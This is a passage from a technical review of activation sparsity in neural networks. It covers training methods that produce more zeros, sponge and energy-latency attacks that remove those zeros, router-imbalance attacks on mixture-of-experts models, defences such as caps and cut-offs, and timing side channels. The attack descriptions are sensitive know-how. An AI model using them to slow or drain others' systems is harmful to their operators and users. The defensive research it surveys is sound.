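This matters when the experts are on different graphics cards. Suppose a model has 8 experts on 8 cards and uses 2 for each token. A batch of 64 tokens creates 128 tasks, or 16 per card if the router spreads them evenly. If an attacker controls 16 of the tokens and sends them all to the same two experts, those two cards have 28 tasks each and the other six have 12 each. If each card's time is proportional to its number of tasks, the layer takes 1.75 times as long, and every user in the batch waits.

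If the attacker controlled all 64 tokens, the two cards would have 64 tasks each and the layer would take four times as long. This maximum slowdown is the number of experts divided by the number chosen per token, assuming the router has no limit on how many tokens it can send to one expert.

On a single card that spends most of its time reading weights, an attacker would do the opposite and spread tokens over as many experts as possible. This gains little except in the smallest batches, because one token uses 2 of the 8 experts, or 25%, but 8 independently routed tokens already use about 90% of them on average.

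## Training and tuning networks to produce more zeros

Developers can also train a network to produce more zeros by itself. Image classifiers that start with about 50% zeros have reached 60 to 67% with almost no loss of accuracy, and small language models have gone above 99%. The extra zeros save work on ordinary inputs, but an attacker might remove them with chosen inputs.

### A penalty on the size of activations

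Georgiadis (2018), in *Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks via Activation Map Compression*, adds a second term, known as an L1 penalty, to the training loss:

E = E₀ + (1/N) · Σ Σ α_l · ‖x_l‖₁

E₀ is the ordinary loss. The outer sum covers the N training images and the inner sum covers the layers. ‖x_l‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all activations in layer l, and α_l sets the weight of that sum relative to the ordinary loss.

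Activations are never negative after ReLU, so the gradient of the penalty with respect to an activation is α_l if the activation is positive and 0 if it is zero. The penalty therefore pushes an activation of 0.01 down just as hard as one of 5, and the small ones reach zero first. A penalty on squared activations would push less as an activation shrank and leave many small nonzero values.

Georgiadis applied the penalty while fine-tuning networks that were already trained. The last column shows density, with accuracy in brackets, for a stronger penalty.

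| Network and dataset | Density | Accuracy | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 53.7% → 23.2% | 98.5% → 98.5% | – |
| MobileNet-V1, CIFAR-10 | 47.4% → 29.5% | 89.2% → 89.7% | – |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 53.8% → 33.7% | 75.8% → 76.1% | 25.3% (68.9%) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 60.6% → 49.5% | 69.6% → 69.9% | 34.3% (68.6%) |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 57.4% → 46.9% | 73.3% → 74.0% | 29.6% (67.7%) |

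The mild penalty did not reduce accuracy in any of the five networks. The small gains in accuracy may come from the extra training, since the networks were compared with their original versions. The stronger penalty lowered accuracy by one point in ResNet-18 and by almost seven points in Inception-V3.

Georgiadis reports speed-ups of up to 1.6 times without loss of accuracy on the larger networks, but these figures are ratios of densities, not measured times. If skipping zeros had no effect on 20% of the run time, Inception-V3 would run only 1.34 times as fast as before.

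### Raising the ReLU threshold

Training can reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking all the activations without producing more zeros. The penalty can also be the same for two lists of activations when one is sparser than the other. In the example layer at the start, the two inputs gave the activations 6, 0, 2, 0 and 2, 2, 0, 4. Both lists add up to 8, although the first has two zeros and the second has only one.

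Kurtz, Kopinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing and Exploiting Activation Sparsity for Fast Neural Network Inference*, use the square Hoyer penalty instead:

H = (Σ |a|)² / Σ a²

The Hoyer penalty gives 1.6 for the first list and 2.7 for the second, and it doesn't change when all activations shrink by the same factor. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) also found a better trade-off with a Hoyer penalty than with L1 in a spiking network. The L1 penalty mainly silenced parts of the network that accounted for little of its computation.

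Kurtz and colleagues then replace ReLU with a version that has a higher threshold T:

FATReLU(x) = x if x ≥ T, and 0 otherwise

In the earlier example of a textured image, batch normalisation produced 1.20, −0.40, 0.80, −0.80, 0.30 and 0.10. With T = 0.25, the 0.10 becomes zero and the other three positive values pass through unchanged. Lowering the bias by 0.25 would also turn the 0.10 into zero, but it would reduce the other three by 0.25 each.

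The full procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the trained network with the Hoyer penalty for 10 to 20 epochs.
2. In each layer separately, raise T and record how the loss changes.
3. Give every layer the highest threshold that keeps its accuracy loss within a small tolerance, such as 0.2%.
4. Retrain for one epoch. If accuracy recovers, try a larger tolerance. If it does not, try a smaller one.

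Without retraining, higher thresholds increased ResNet-18's average sparsity by less than 3%. Retraining allows higher thresholds, but Kurtz and colleagues found that each layer has a sharp limit beyond which accuracy does not recover, even after long retraining. They suspect that too high a threshold interrupts the flow of information through the layer, but have not confirmed this. When pruning weights, by contrast, a developer can trade accuracy for sparsity gradually.

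The function jumps from 0 to T at the threshold, which makes it hard to use when training a network from scratch (*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, 2026). It works best when added to a network that has already been trained.

The table shows average sparsity on ImageNet after each kind of training. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3% in all cases.

| Network | Original | L1 | Hoyer | Hoyer and thresholds |
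|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 54% | 61% | 65% |
| MobileNet | 48% | 52% | 58% | 60% |

L1 looks much weaker here than in Georgiadis's results, where ResNet-18 gained 11 percentage points, but the two papers may average differently. Kurtz and colleagues start from 53% zeros and Georgiadis from 39%. That gap would make sense if Kurtz and colleagues weight every layer equally and Georgiadis counts all activations together, because the early layers are the largest and the densest.

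Kurtz and colleagues also measured run time on an ordinary Intel processor, using their own software for skipping zeros. The next table shows the time for 64 images.

| Network | No skipping | Skipping, original network | Skipping, after training for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 107 ms | 68 ms | 61 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 256 ms | 195 ms | 181 ms |
| MobileNet | 63 ms | 59 ms | 50 ms |

In the two ResNets, most of the saving comes from zeros the networks already produce without sparsity training. Training for sparsity made them another 12% and 8% faster, and MobileNet 18% faster. Very wide networks gained more. A ResNet-101 of double width went from 63% to 84% zeros and ran 2.57 times as fast as it did without skipping zeros.

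### Sponge poisoning in reverse

Some of the researchers who devised sponge poisoning later turned its reward for non-zero activations into a penalty. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2023), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption of Deep Learning Models by Energy-Aware Training*, minimise

Σ L(x, y, w) + λ · Σ a² / (a² + σ)

This loss has a plus sign where the poisoning loss has a minus sign, and its penalty covers all training images. The paper's pseudocode still has the minus sign, so a developer who copied it would train a poisoned network.

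The second term depends on how many activations are non-zero and very little on their size, so the penalty mainly pushes small activations toward zero. L1, by contrast, pushes all activations toward zero equally hard.

For each network, Lazzaro and colleagues chose the settings that used the least energy while keeping accuracy within 3% of ordinary training. The energy ratios come from the same simulator as those for sponge poisoning.

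| Dataset | Network | Energy ratio | Fall in energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.76 → 0.55 | 28% | 91% → 93% |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 0.69 → 0.63 | 9% | 90% → 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.73 → 0.61 | 16% | 92% → 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 21% | 91% → 88% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 7% | 76% → 78% |
| CelebA | VGG16 | 0.63 → 0.54 | 14% | 77% → 78% |

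With the penalty, the number of non-zero values after ReLU in VGG16 fell to about a tenth of the original on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but energy fell by only 21% and 9% respectively. Energy fell less because the convolution outputs, before ReLU, are rarely zero and the penalty hardly changed them, and because much of the simulated chip's energy use does not depend on zeros.

### Adapting a network to flat pictures

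A developer who knows what kind of picture a network will process may be able to increase sparsity without a penalty, by fine-tuning on similar pictures. Müller and Quiring fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 2,510 flat ImageNet photographs, such as underwater scenes, and tested it on 216 others. Sparsity on these rose by 4.5% on average. Fine-tuning on the same number of random photographs did not increase it, so the gain came from the choice of photographs, not the extra training.

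This could help an underwater camera, for instance. But the test was small, Müller and Quiring call it preliminary, and they do not report the effect on accuracy.

### Language models return to ReLU

Most language models now use smoother functions instead of ReLU, which perform slightly better but don't produce exact zeros. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh and colleagues compared ReLU with smoother functions by training models of the older OPT design with each. They also swapped ReLU into existing models such as Falcon and Llama. According to Cetin and colleagues, ReLU hardly reduced quality and could in theory make inference up to three times as fast, but the paper didn't provide the software needed to achieve this.

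ProSparse adds further steps to increase sparsity in models such as Llama 2. According to Tasou and colleagues, developers replace the smooth activation function with ReLU, continue training with an L1 penalty that grows in stages, and then raise the activation threshold. TurboSparse applies ReLU to both the gate and the up values, so a neuron outputs zero if either is negative.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models and Modded-NanoGPT, a small model with 162 million parameters, use squared ReLU from the start. Zhu and colleagues found that Modded-NanoGPT's sparsity rose from about 50% to 82% during training without any penalty.

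Zhu and colleagues use these zeros to save memory during training. Their format, BitSparse, stores the non-zero values and one bit per position, which reduced memory per token by about 30% in both Modded-NanoGPT and Nemotron-H. The format does not save time, because the graphics card still multiplies the zeros. A batch of text that produces unusually few zeros would therefore use more memory but require no extra multiplications.

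### Above 99% zeros

Cetin and colleagues, at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, trained models with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 billion parameters from scratch, on 10 to 40 billion tokens of web text. They used ReLU for the gate values and added an L1 penalty:

λ · (1/L) · Σ (1/MN) · Σ |h|

Here L is the number of layers, M the number of tokens, N the number of neurons per layer and h the product of a neuron's gate and up values. The penalty is thus λ times the average size of an activation. After tests of eight strengths on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper recommends λ = 0.00002.

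The table compares versions of that model, which has 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests, and speed is relative to ReLU without a penalty.

| Version | Active neurons per layer | Accuracy | Speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 47.1% | −0.5% | 5.82 mJ |
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 46.4% | – | 5.77 mJ |
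| ReLU, recommended penalty | 29 | 46.2% | +17.9% | 5.07 mJ |
| The same, with dead neurons revived | 29 | 46.6% | +19.1% | 4.96 mJ |
| ReLU, delayed penalty | 108 | 45.9% | +1.9% | 5.76 mJ |

Accuracy is 0.2 points lower with the penalty than with ReLU alone, and the switch from SiLU to ReLU lowers it by another 0.7. Differences this small may be due to chance. Cetin and colleagues write that performance is maintained up to a penalty strength of λ = 0.00003, yet one of their tables shows accuracy falling to 44.8% at that strength.

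The recommended penalty leaves more than 30% of neurons dead, meaning they stay at zero for all of the roughly one million tokens in a training step. Most die early in training. The researchers revived them by mixing a little random noise into their weights after every step, which almost eliminated dead neurons and kept the number of active neurons per layer at 29. Starting training without a penalty and then adding it gradually also kept neurons alive, but it left 108 active per layer, even though the final penalty was 15 times as strong.

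### Turning scattered zeros into speed on a graphics card

The neuron-skipping methods in the last section mostly save time by reading fewer weights for a single user. Cetin and colleagues target batches of thousands of tokens. The graphics card uses each weight many times in such a batch, so its calculating speed is the limit. Skipping is harder with these batches because ordinary software uses tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers very quickly.

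Their software processes a feed-forward layer in three steps:

1. The card calculates all gate values in tiles, each of which covers a group of tokens and, for example, 256 neurons.
2. Before a tile goes to the card's main memory, the program packs each token's positive values together with their positions. One version has 32 places per token and tile. Older formats pack a token's entire row at once, which requires an extra pass over the data.
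3. A second program takes each token separately. For every active neuron on its list, it calculates the up value, multiplies it by the gate value and adds the neuron's contribution to the output.

Cetin and colleagues call this format TwELL. For training, they use a second format that keeps a short list for most tokens and stores unusually dense ones in full.

They measured the gains on H100 graphics cards, compared with the same models without a penalty and with ordinary software.

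| Parameters | Accuracy | Inference speed | Inference energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% → 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% → 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% → 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% → 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

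Larger models gained more, partly because they were sparser. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. The largest sparse model used more training memory because it processed more text at a time, which is probably also part of why it trained faster.

Over 99% of the activations are zero, but inference is only about 20% faster because the card still calculates every gate value and runs the attention layers in full.

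### Sparser networks have further to fall

Suppose skipping zeros cannot shorten 20% of a chip's dense run time. By the formula for zero-skipping chips, a network with a density of 0.5 takes 60% of the dense run time on ordinary inputs. If training reduces its density to 0.05, it takes 24%. An input that removed every zero would make either version take the full dense run time, so the first could take up to 1.7 times as long as usual and the second up to 4.2 times as long.

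Chosen inputs can slow the sparser network more relative to its usual speed, but even in the worst case it runs no slower than it would without zero-skipping, apart from the overhead of looking for zeros.

Published measurements show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Each ratio in the table is the time or energy without skipping divided by the time or energy on ordinary inputs. If overhead is negligible, this ratio is the largest possible increase.

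| Network | Measure | Ordinary training | Trained for sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Time, Intel processor | 1.57× | 1.76× |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Time, Intel processor | 1.31× | 1.42× |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | Time, Intel processor | 1.06× | 1.26× |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | Simulated energy | 1.32× | 1.82× |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Simulated energy | 1.49× | 1.89× |

The software that Cetin and colleagues wrote adds noticeable overhead. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with 29 active neurons per layer ran 17.9% faster than with ordinary software, but one with 108 ran only 1.9% faster. A straight line through the two run times puts the break-even point at about 120 active neurons, or 2% of the layer. This is a rough estimate because the two models were trained separately, but it fits the finding that the software slows down the model trained without a sparsity penalty, which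 has 911 active neurons per layer.

A text that activated more than about 120 neurons per layer on average could therefore make this model slower than if it skipped nothing. One dense token would not be enough, because the card processes many tokens at once, and Cetin and colleagues found that single dense tokens rarely delayed a layer. But the first few tokens of any text activate far more neurons than later ones, so a large batch of very short prompts might come closer to slowing the model.

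### How much of the gap an attacker could reach

No known attack removes every zero, so the effect of extra sparsity depends on how crafted inputs work on a sparser network. Flat images raised ResNet-18's density from 0.592 to 0.710, which is a relative increase of a fifth, an absolute increase of about 0.12, or a loss of 29% of the zeros. Applying these descriptions to other networks gives very different predictions. The table applies each description to the two densities above, with the same fixed 20% of run time.

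| If the attack always | Slowdown from density 0.5 | Slowdown from density 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises density by a fifth | 1.13× | 1.03× |
| Adds 0.12 to density | 1.16× | 1.39× |
| Removes 29% of the zeros | 1.19× | 1.92× |

Training for sparsity would make the attack weaker in the first case and much stronger in the third. Even in the third case, the sparser network under attack would take 46% of the dense run time, less than the 60% that the other network takes on ordinary inputs.

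The savings from training with a sparsity penalty may or may not survive inputs chosen to remove them. The penalty trains the network to produce zeros on training images, but it does not discourage dense activations on inputs the network never sees in training. The method also removes no activation permanently, which Georgiadis presents as an advantage because the network can still use its full capacity when it needs to. An attacker could choose inputs that use this capacity and so reduce the savings.

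Raised thresholds could make simple attacks harder. In the earlier one-channel example, the flat image's activations were all between 0.16 and 0.22, and the textured image's were 1.20, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.25 would set all of the flat image's values to zero but only one of the textured image's, making the flat image the sparser of the two. The sparsity attack also left many values only just above zero. An attacker who knew the thresholds could push activations above them, but would have to change the activations more.

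Dead neurons also limit how far an attacker can raise a model's density. If 30% of the neurons can never become active, density cannot exceed 70%. However, a neuron that stays inactive over a million tokens of ordinary web text might still respond to an unusual input. Reviving dead neurons to improve accuracy would also remove this protection.

The image attacks described earlier targeted networks that weren't trained for sparsity, so they offer only indirect evidence about networks that were. Flat images removed 29% of the zeros in ResNet-18 but only 11% in DenseNet-161, the sparsest of Müller and Quiring's seven networks. This counts against the most worrying row of the table, but the two networks also differ in design, and DenseNet-161's density of 0.4 is far above 0.05. Attacking the same ResNet-18 before and after training for sparsity would be a better test.

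## Defences and worst-case design

Even if a network is trained to produce more zero activations, an attacker can still choose inputs that remove them. The first researchers to test defences tried to restore the zeros.

### Restoring the zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues tested four methods against their own white-box attack, with no limit on how visible the attacker's changes could be:

- Activation thresholding sets every activation below a cut-off to zero. Each layer has its own cut-off, which starts at the layer's mean activation on attack images. The defender then adjusts it until the number of zeros rises at a tolerable loss of accuracy.
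- Adversarial training adds attack images to the training set and retrains the network.
- Input quantisation rounds each pixel to a small number of brightness levels.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail before the image enters the network.

None of these defences worked well. Thresholds that did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images had almost no effect on the attack. At a 5% loss of accuracy, thresholding undid only 6 to 8% of the attack's effect on sparsity. On one CIFAR-10 network, rounding pixels to 4 bits or compressing images at quality 85 out of 100 undid 5 to 6%, with the same loss of accuracy. Adversarial training was about as ineffective. If an attack lowers sparsity from 60% to 35%, undoing 8% of the fall brings it back to only 37%.

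These results are for an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could account for it when searching for attack images, and the defence would then probably recover even less.

In one respect, though, the test was unusually hard for rounding, because the attack could change pixels by far more than an invisible change would. With 4 bits, neighbouring brightness levels are 16 steps apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale. An invisible change to a CIFAR-10 image averages about four steps per value, so rounding might erase much of it.

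Adversarial training may have failed because attack images keep their labels. A training loss that measures only wrong answers does little to change how the network processes such images, and the paper mentions no penalty on non-zero activations during retraining. Adding that penalty for the attack images would test this defence more directly.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* suggests further work on cleaning up images, for instance by smoothing them, adding noise or reconstructing them with a second network. Smoothing could backfire in a ResNet, because flatter images produce denser activations there. Adding noise tends to make activations sparser but may reduce accuracy. The survey also notes that any such step must use less energy than the attack would add, which probably rules out a large reconstruction network.

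Pruning permanently removes computation, so dense inputs need less of it too. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) pruned weights and neurons in poisoned models for sensor data. Gu and colleagues report that this cut the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times. The test provides little evidence about how well pruning works against crafted inputs, because the attack was in the model.

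### Why small activations are hard to remove

The sparsity attack mostly raises values from just below zero to just above it, so a low threshold seems like an obvious defence. The textured image in the earlier example had the activations 1.20, 0, 0.80, 0, 0.30 and 0.10. Suppose an attack raises the two zeros to 0.05. A threshold of 0.08 sets both back to zero and leaves the other four activations unchanged.

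If the attacker raises the two values to 0.12, a threshold high enough to delete them also deletes the 0.10 that belongs to the ordinary image. Real networks have this problem even without an adaptive attacker, because ordinary images produce useful activations of every size. A threshold deletes some small but useful activations for every input, and the errors carry over from layer to layer. Retraining helps only up to the sharp limit that Kurtz and colleagues found in each layer.

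### Cut-offs and the honest inputs they reject

Shumailov and colleagues propose limiting the time or energy that each inference can use. Before deployment, the defender measures how much ordinary inputs need and sets a cut-off. The system stops any inference that exceeds the cut-off and returns an error message.

The table applies this idea to the paper's simulated energy figures, in millijoules. It sets the cut-off three standard deviations above the average energy for a photograph, assuming that the spreads in the paper are standard deviations.

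| Network | Average photograph | Cut-off | Average L-BFGS image | Average genetic image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 53.4 (rejected) | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 | 164.8 | 164.7 | 160.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 | 257.0 | 258.5 (rejected) | 254.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 | 150.8 | 152.6 (rejected) | 149.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 | 289.0 | 288.4 | 287.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 | 240.0 | 237.7 | 239.8 |
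| MobileNetV2 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.5 (rejected) | 84.5 |

The cut-off rejects the average L-BFGS image in four networks and the average genetic image in none. It still limits the damage by capping each input's energy use at 1.6 to 2.9% above the average.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* gives the range of energy use for ordinary test images in four combinations of network and dataset. A defence that rejected any image using more energy than the top of this range would have stopped the average flat image in ResNet-18 but not in MobileNetV2. In all four combinations, it would have let through the average image from the sparsity attack and from both searches.

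A cut-off also rejects harmless inputs. If the energy use of photographs follows a bell curve, a cut-off three standard deviations above the average would reject about one in 740. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would lose one roughly every 25 seconds. In practice the losses would come in clusters, since pictures of sky or open water tend to produce dense activations. An underwater camera with a cut-off based on ImageNet might reject a large share of its pictures, so the defender should base the cut-off on measurements taken where the device will be used.

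An attacker who can alter someone else's pictures can exploit the cut-off by pushing a picture just over the limit. The victim then gets no answer, which may be worse than a slow one, and the chip has still spent the energy up to the cut-off. Shumailov and colleagues think a cut-off is often enough to protect against battery drain, but not enough for systems that must respond in time.

The usual limits on the number of requests per user are not enough, because a sponge example makes each request use more time or energy. A service could instead give each user an allowance of computing time or energy. Honest users whose pictures activate many neurons would get fewer answers, but no single picture would fail.

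### Capping the number of activations

Top-k methods in language models hold the work per token constant by keeping the same number of activations each time. An image classifier could use the same idea as a cap. The chip would drop a layer's smallest activations only when the number of nonzero activations exceeded a budget.

A cap has an advantage over a threshold here. An ordinary image that stays within the cap loses nothing, while an attack image loses its smallest activations, which are largely the ones the attack added. Suppose skipping zeros cannot shorten 20% of the run time and ordinary density is 0.4. An ordinary input then takes 0.52 of the dense run time. The worst input takes 1.9 times as long as that without a cap, but only 1.15 times as long with a cap at a density of 0.5, which limits it to 0.6 of the dense run time.

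As with top-k, an attacker could still try to make the cap delete important activations. The chip also needs extra circuits to find the smallest values. On a chip with separate lanes, like Cnvlutin, a cap on the whole layer is not enough, because the surviving activations could all be in one lane and the others would have to wait. Each lane would need its own cap. Krithivasan and colleagues did not test any cap.

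### Planning for the dense run time

A system with a deadline has to be fast enough for the worst input. In the earlier driving example, the attack cut the number of frames processed in 600 milliseconds from 30 to 21, but 21 is only the result of one search. An ordinary frame takes 20 milliseconds at a density of 0.525, so a frame that produced no zero activations would take 20 / 0.525 = 38 milliseconds.

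| Frames | Time per frame | Frames in 600 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 ms | 30 |
| Under the published attack | 28 ms | 21 |
| No zeros at all | 38 ms | 15 |

The manufacturer can therefore promise only 15 frames. To guarantee 30, it needs a chip about 1.9 times as fast, which could process 30 frames without skipping any computations. Krithivasan and colleagues write that such over-design essentially loses the benefits of sparsity.

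If a chip must meet its deadlines even when there are no zeros to skip, sparsity can't reduce the speed it needs, but can still save energy. On ordinary frames, the chip skips zeros, finishes early and can idle until the next frame arrives. This saves the energy of the skipped multiplications, though the chip keeps drawing static power unless it can switch itself off. An attacker who removes the zeros can take away this energy saving for as long as the attack lasts, but can't make the system miss a deadline this way.

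Where a faster chip is too expensive, Shumailov and colleagues recommend a fallback. They cite draft safety standards under which a self-driving car that cannot determine how to proceed slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. This prevents a crash caused by late model outputs, but an attacker who can trigger the fallback can stop the car.

### Interval bounds on density

Planning for the dense run time would be wasteful if no valid image could come close to it. Shumailov and colleagues checked this with interval bound propagation, a method that other researchers developed to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. It works like this:

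1. Give every pixel the interval of all valid values, such as 0 to 1.
2. For each neuron, calculate the highest possible total by combining positive weights with the top of each input interval and negative weights with the bottom. Do the opposite for the lowest total.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends, and use the result as the input interval for the next layer.
4. At the end, count the values whose interval is exactly 0 to 0. No valid image can make them non-zero.

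For example, an edge detector with weights −1 and 1 and a bias of −0.1 has totals between −1.1 and 0.9. It can be active, so it counts towards the maximum density. With a bias of −1.2, the totals would lie between −2.2 and −0.2, so the neuron would output zero for every image.

The method never sets the limit too low, but it often sets it too high because it treats each neuron separately. The mirror-image detector, with weights 1 and −1 and the same bias of −0.1, also has totals between −1.1 and 0.9. The method therefore allows both detectors to be active at the same position, a density of 100%, although no image can activate both there. The same thing happens in every later layer, where the method combines extreme values that cannot occur together.

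The table compares the bounds with figures for ordinary photographs. Shumailov and colleagues calculated bounds only for the whole network, so the last column is an estimate for the values after ReLU, which matter most for skipping multiplications. The estimate is based on the assumption that all zeros occur among those values.

| Network | Photographs, whole network | Bound, whole network | Photographs, after ReLU | Estimated bound, after ReLU |
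|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.869 | 0.981 | 0.596 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.867 | 0.998 | 0.572 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.857 | 0.994 | 0.545 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.804 | 0.829 | 0.523 | 0.58 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.751 | 0.811 | 0.404 | 0.55 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.487 | 0.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.873 | 0.996 | 0.646 | 0.99 |

For the ResNets and MobileNetV2, the bounds guarantee little saving over dense computation, so a designer might as well plan for activations without zeros. The DenseNets are an exception. If the estimate is right, no image can raise DenseNet-121's density after ReLU by much more than a tenth, so a chip built for that network could rely on most of its usual speed.

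The calculation assumes full numerical precision. Many chips round activations to fewer bits, which turns some small values into zeros and lowers the true maximum.

### Detecting an attack

A defender can also watch for attacks while the system is running. Krithivasan and colleagues suggest alerting the user when time or energy use goes beyond a certain range. They note that this reveals the attack but does not undo its effect. The owner still has to respond, for example by blocking the sender or switching to a smaller network.

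One inference that uses an unusual amount of time or energy is weak evidence of an attack, because the attack's effect may be no larger than the ordinary variation between pictures. Averaging over many pictures makes the effect easier to detect. If ordinary pictures vary with a standard deviation of 1% and an attack adds 1% to each, a typical attacked picture is one standard deviation above normal. The average of 100 independent pictures has a standard deviation of only 0.1%, so the same attack raises it ten standard deviations above normal. This fits the earlier processor test, in which about 100 readings of each type were enough. Shumailov and colleagues needed about three times as many when the temperature was changing.

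An attacker can hide by sending few images. If 1% of the images are attacks, they raise the average by 0.01%, though they also do only a hundredth of the damage they would do if every image were an attack. False alarms are also a problem, because a camera that points at the sky for an hour produces the same signal as an attack.

What a defence measures matters as much as how many readings it takes. Measuring run time would not detect an attack on a chip that only gates its multipliers, because gating saves energy but not time. It would also miss the per-input attack on spiking networks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, which hardly delayed the networks' answers or even sped them up. Counting spikes would be much more useful there. The paper lists input monitoring and training for lower spike rates as future work.

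Gu and colleagues mention monitoring activation density as a defence, which is an attractive option for conventional networks. A chip that skips zeros already has to find the non-zero activations, so counting them should take little extra work. A density check can still miss flat images. In the survey's MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, flat images produced slightly lower density than the average photograph. Missing them does no harm to that network, but a defender who tests only MobileNetV2 might wrongly conclude that flat images are harmless to other networks.

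Flat images may be detectable because their energy ratios are too similar. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the survey's energy ratios ranged from 84.96% to 88.30% for ordinary images, but only from 88.45% to 88.48% for flat images. A long run of almost identical readings would be suspicious even if the average were normal. The attacker could avoid this by mixing in dense photographs, which look normal except for their density.

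### What zeros reveal

When a network's run time depends on zeros in the data, the timing can reveal information about that data. *Leaky Nets* (2021) timed a small network that skipped zeros and used the timing to identify which pixels were zero, which was enough to recover handwritten digits reasonably well. The method did not work for general images, which contain few zeros.

Zeros inside the network can also leak information. *FeatureBleed* (2026) studies services that add stored data about a person to a request before running the network. The share of zeros depends on this private data, so the response time can reveal some of it to whoever sent the request. The paper reports this leak on Intel AMX, an accelerator built into recent Xeon processors, and on NVIDIA's A100 graphics card. Hiding or randomising the network's confidence scores did not prevent the leak, because it comes from the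 response time.

The A100 result is surprising, since graphics cards generally gain little from scattered zeros, and it deserves independent confirmation. But a small, repeatable difference in time can leak information, even if it is far too small to be a useful speed-up.

Attackers can also learn the structure and weights of the owner's network. *SparseLock* (2023), a proposal for protecting accelerators, describes an attack by Hua and colleagues that infers a network's structure from its memory traffic and can determine weights from the effect of skipped values. Skipped values can reveal weights because a ReLU neuron switches on at a point set by its weights and bias. Someone who can vary the input and see when the number of non-zero values changes learns something about that point. SparseLock also describes a timing attack on sparse accelerators that reveals a kernel's size. It uses the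 edges of the image, where the kernel hangs over and changes the number of non-zero outputs.

A chip would avoid both problems if it carried out every multiplication and fetched every weight, whatever the input. An attacker would then have no saving to remove, and the timing would contain no information about zeros. However, the whole saving would also be lost on ordinary inputs, so VGG16 on the simulated Cnvlutin chip would take about 1.9 times as long on ordinary pictures.

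A compromise is to skip zeros but hold back each answer until the dense run time has passed.

| Execution | Time saved | Energy saved | Input can slow it down | Response time reveals zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip zeros, answer at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skip zeros, wait for dense run time | No | Yes | No | No |
| Skip nothing | No | No | No | No |

Holding each result until the dense run time has passed suits a system that already plans for that time. Dense inputs can still drain the battery faster, and someone who can measure power or memory traffic can still tell when the computation finished. Even a chip that skips no multiplications may draw slightly less power when it multiplies by zero.

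Stronger protection against such measurements is available, but *Double Strike* (2026) notes that the standard countermeasures increase inference time, energy use and the hardware required. MACPruning uses fewer resources. It skips randomly chosen pixels so that an attacker's measurements no longer line up, but *Double Strike* shows that this method itself leaks information.

A designer could also round response times up to a few fixed levels, such as 60%, 80% and 100% of the dense run time. An ordinary input that needs 52% would then take 60%, which keeps most of the speed-up. With three levels, each response time would reveal at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), but a dense input could still raise the run time to 100%.
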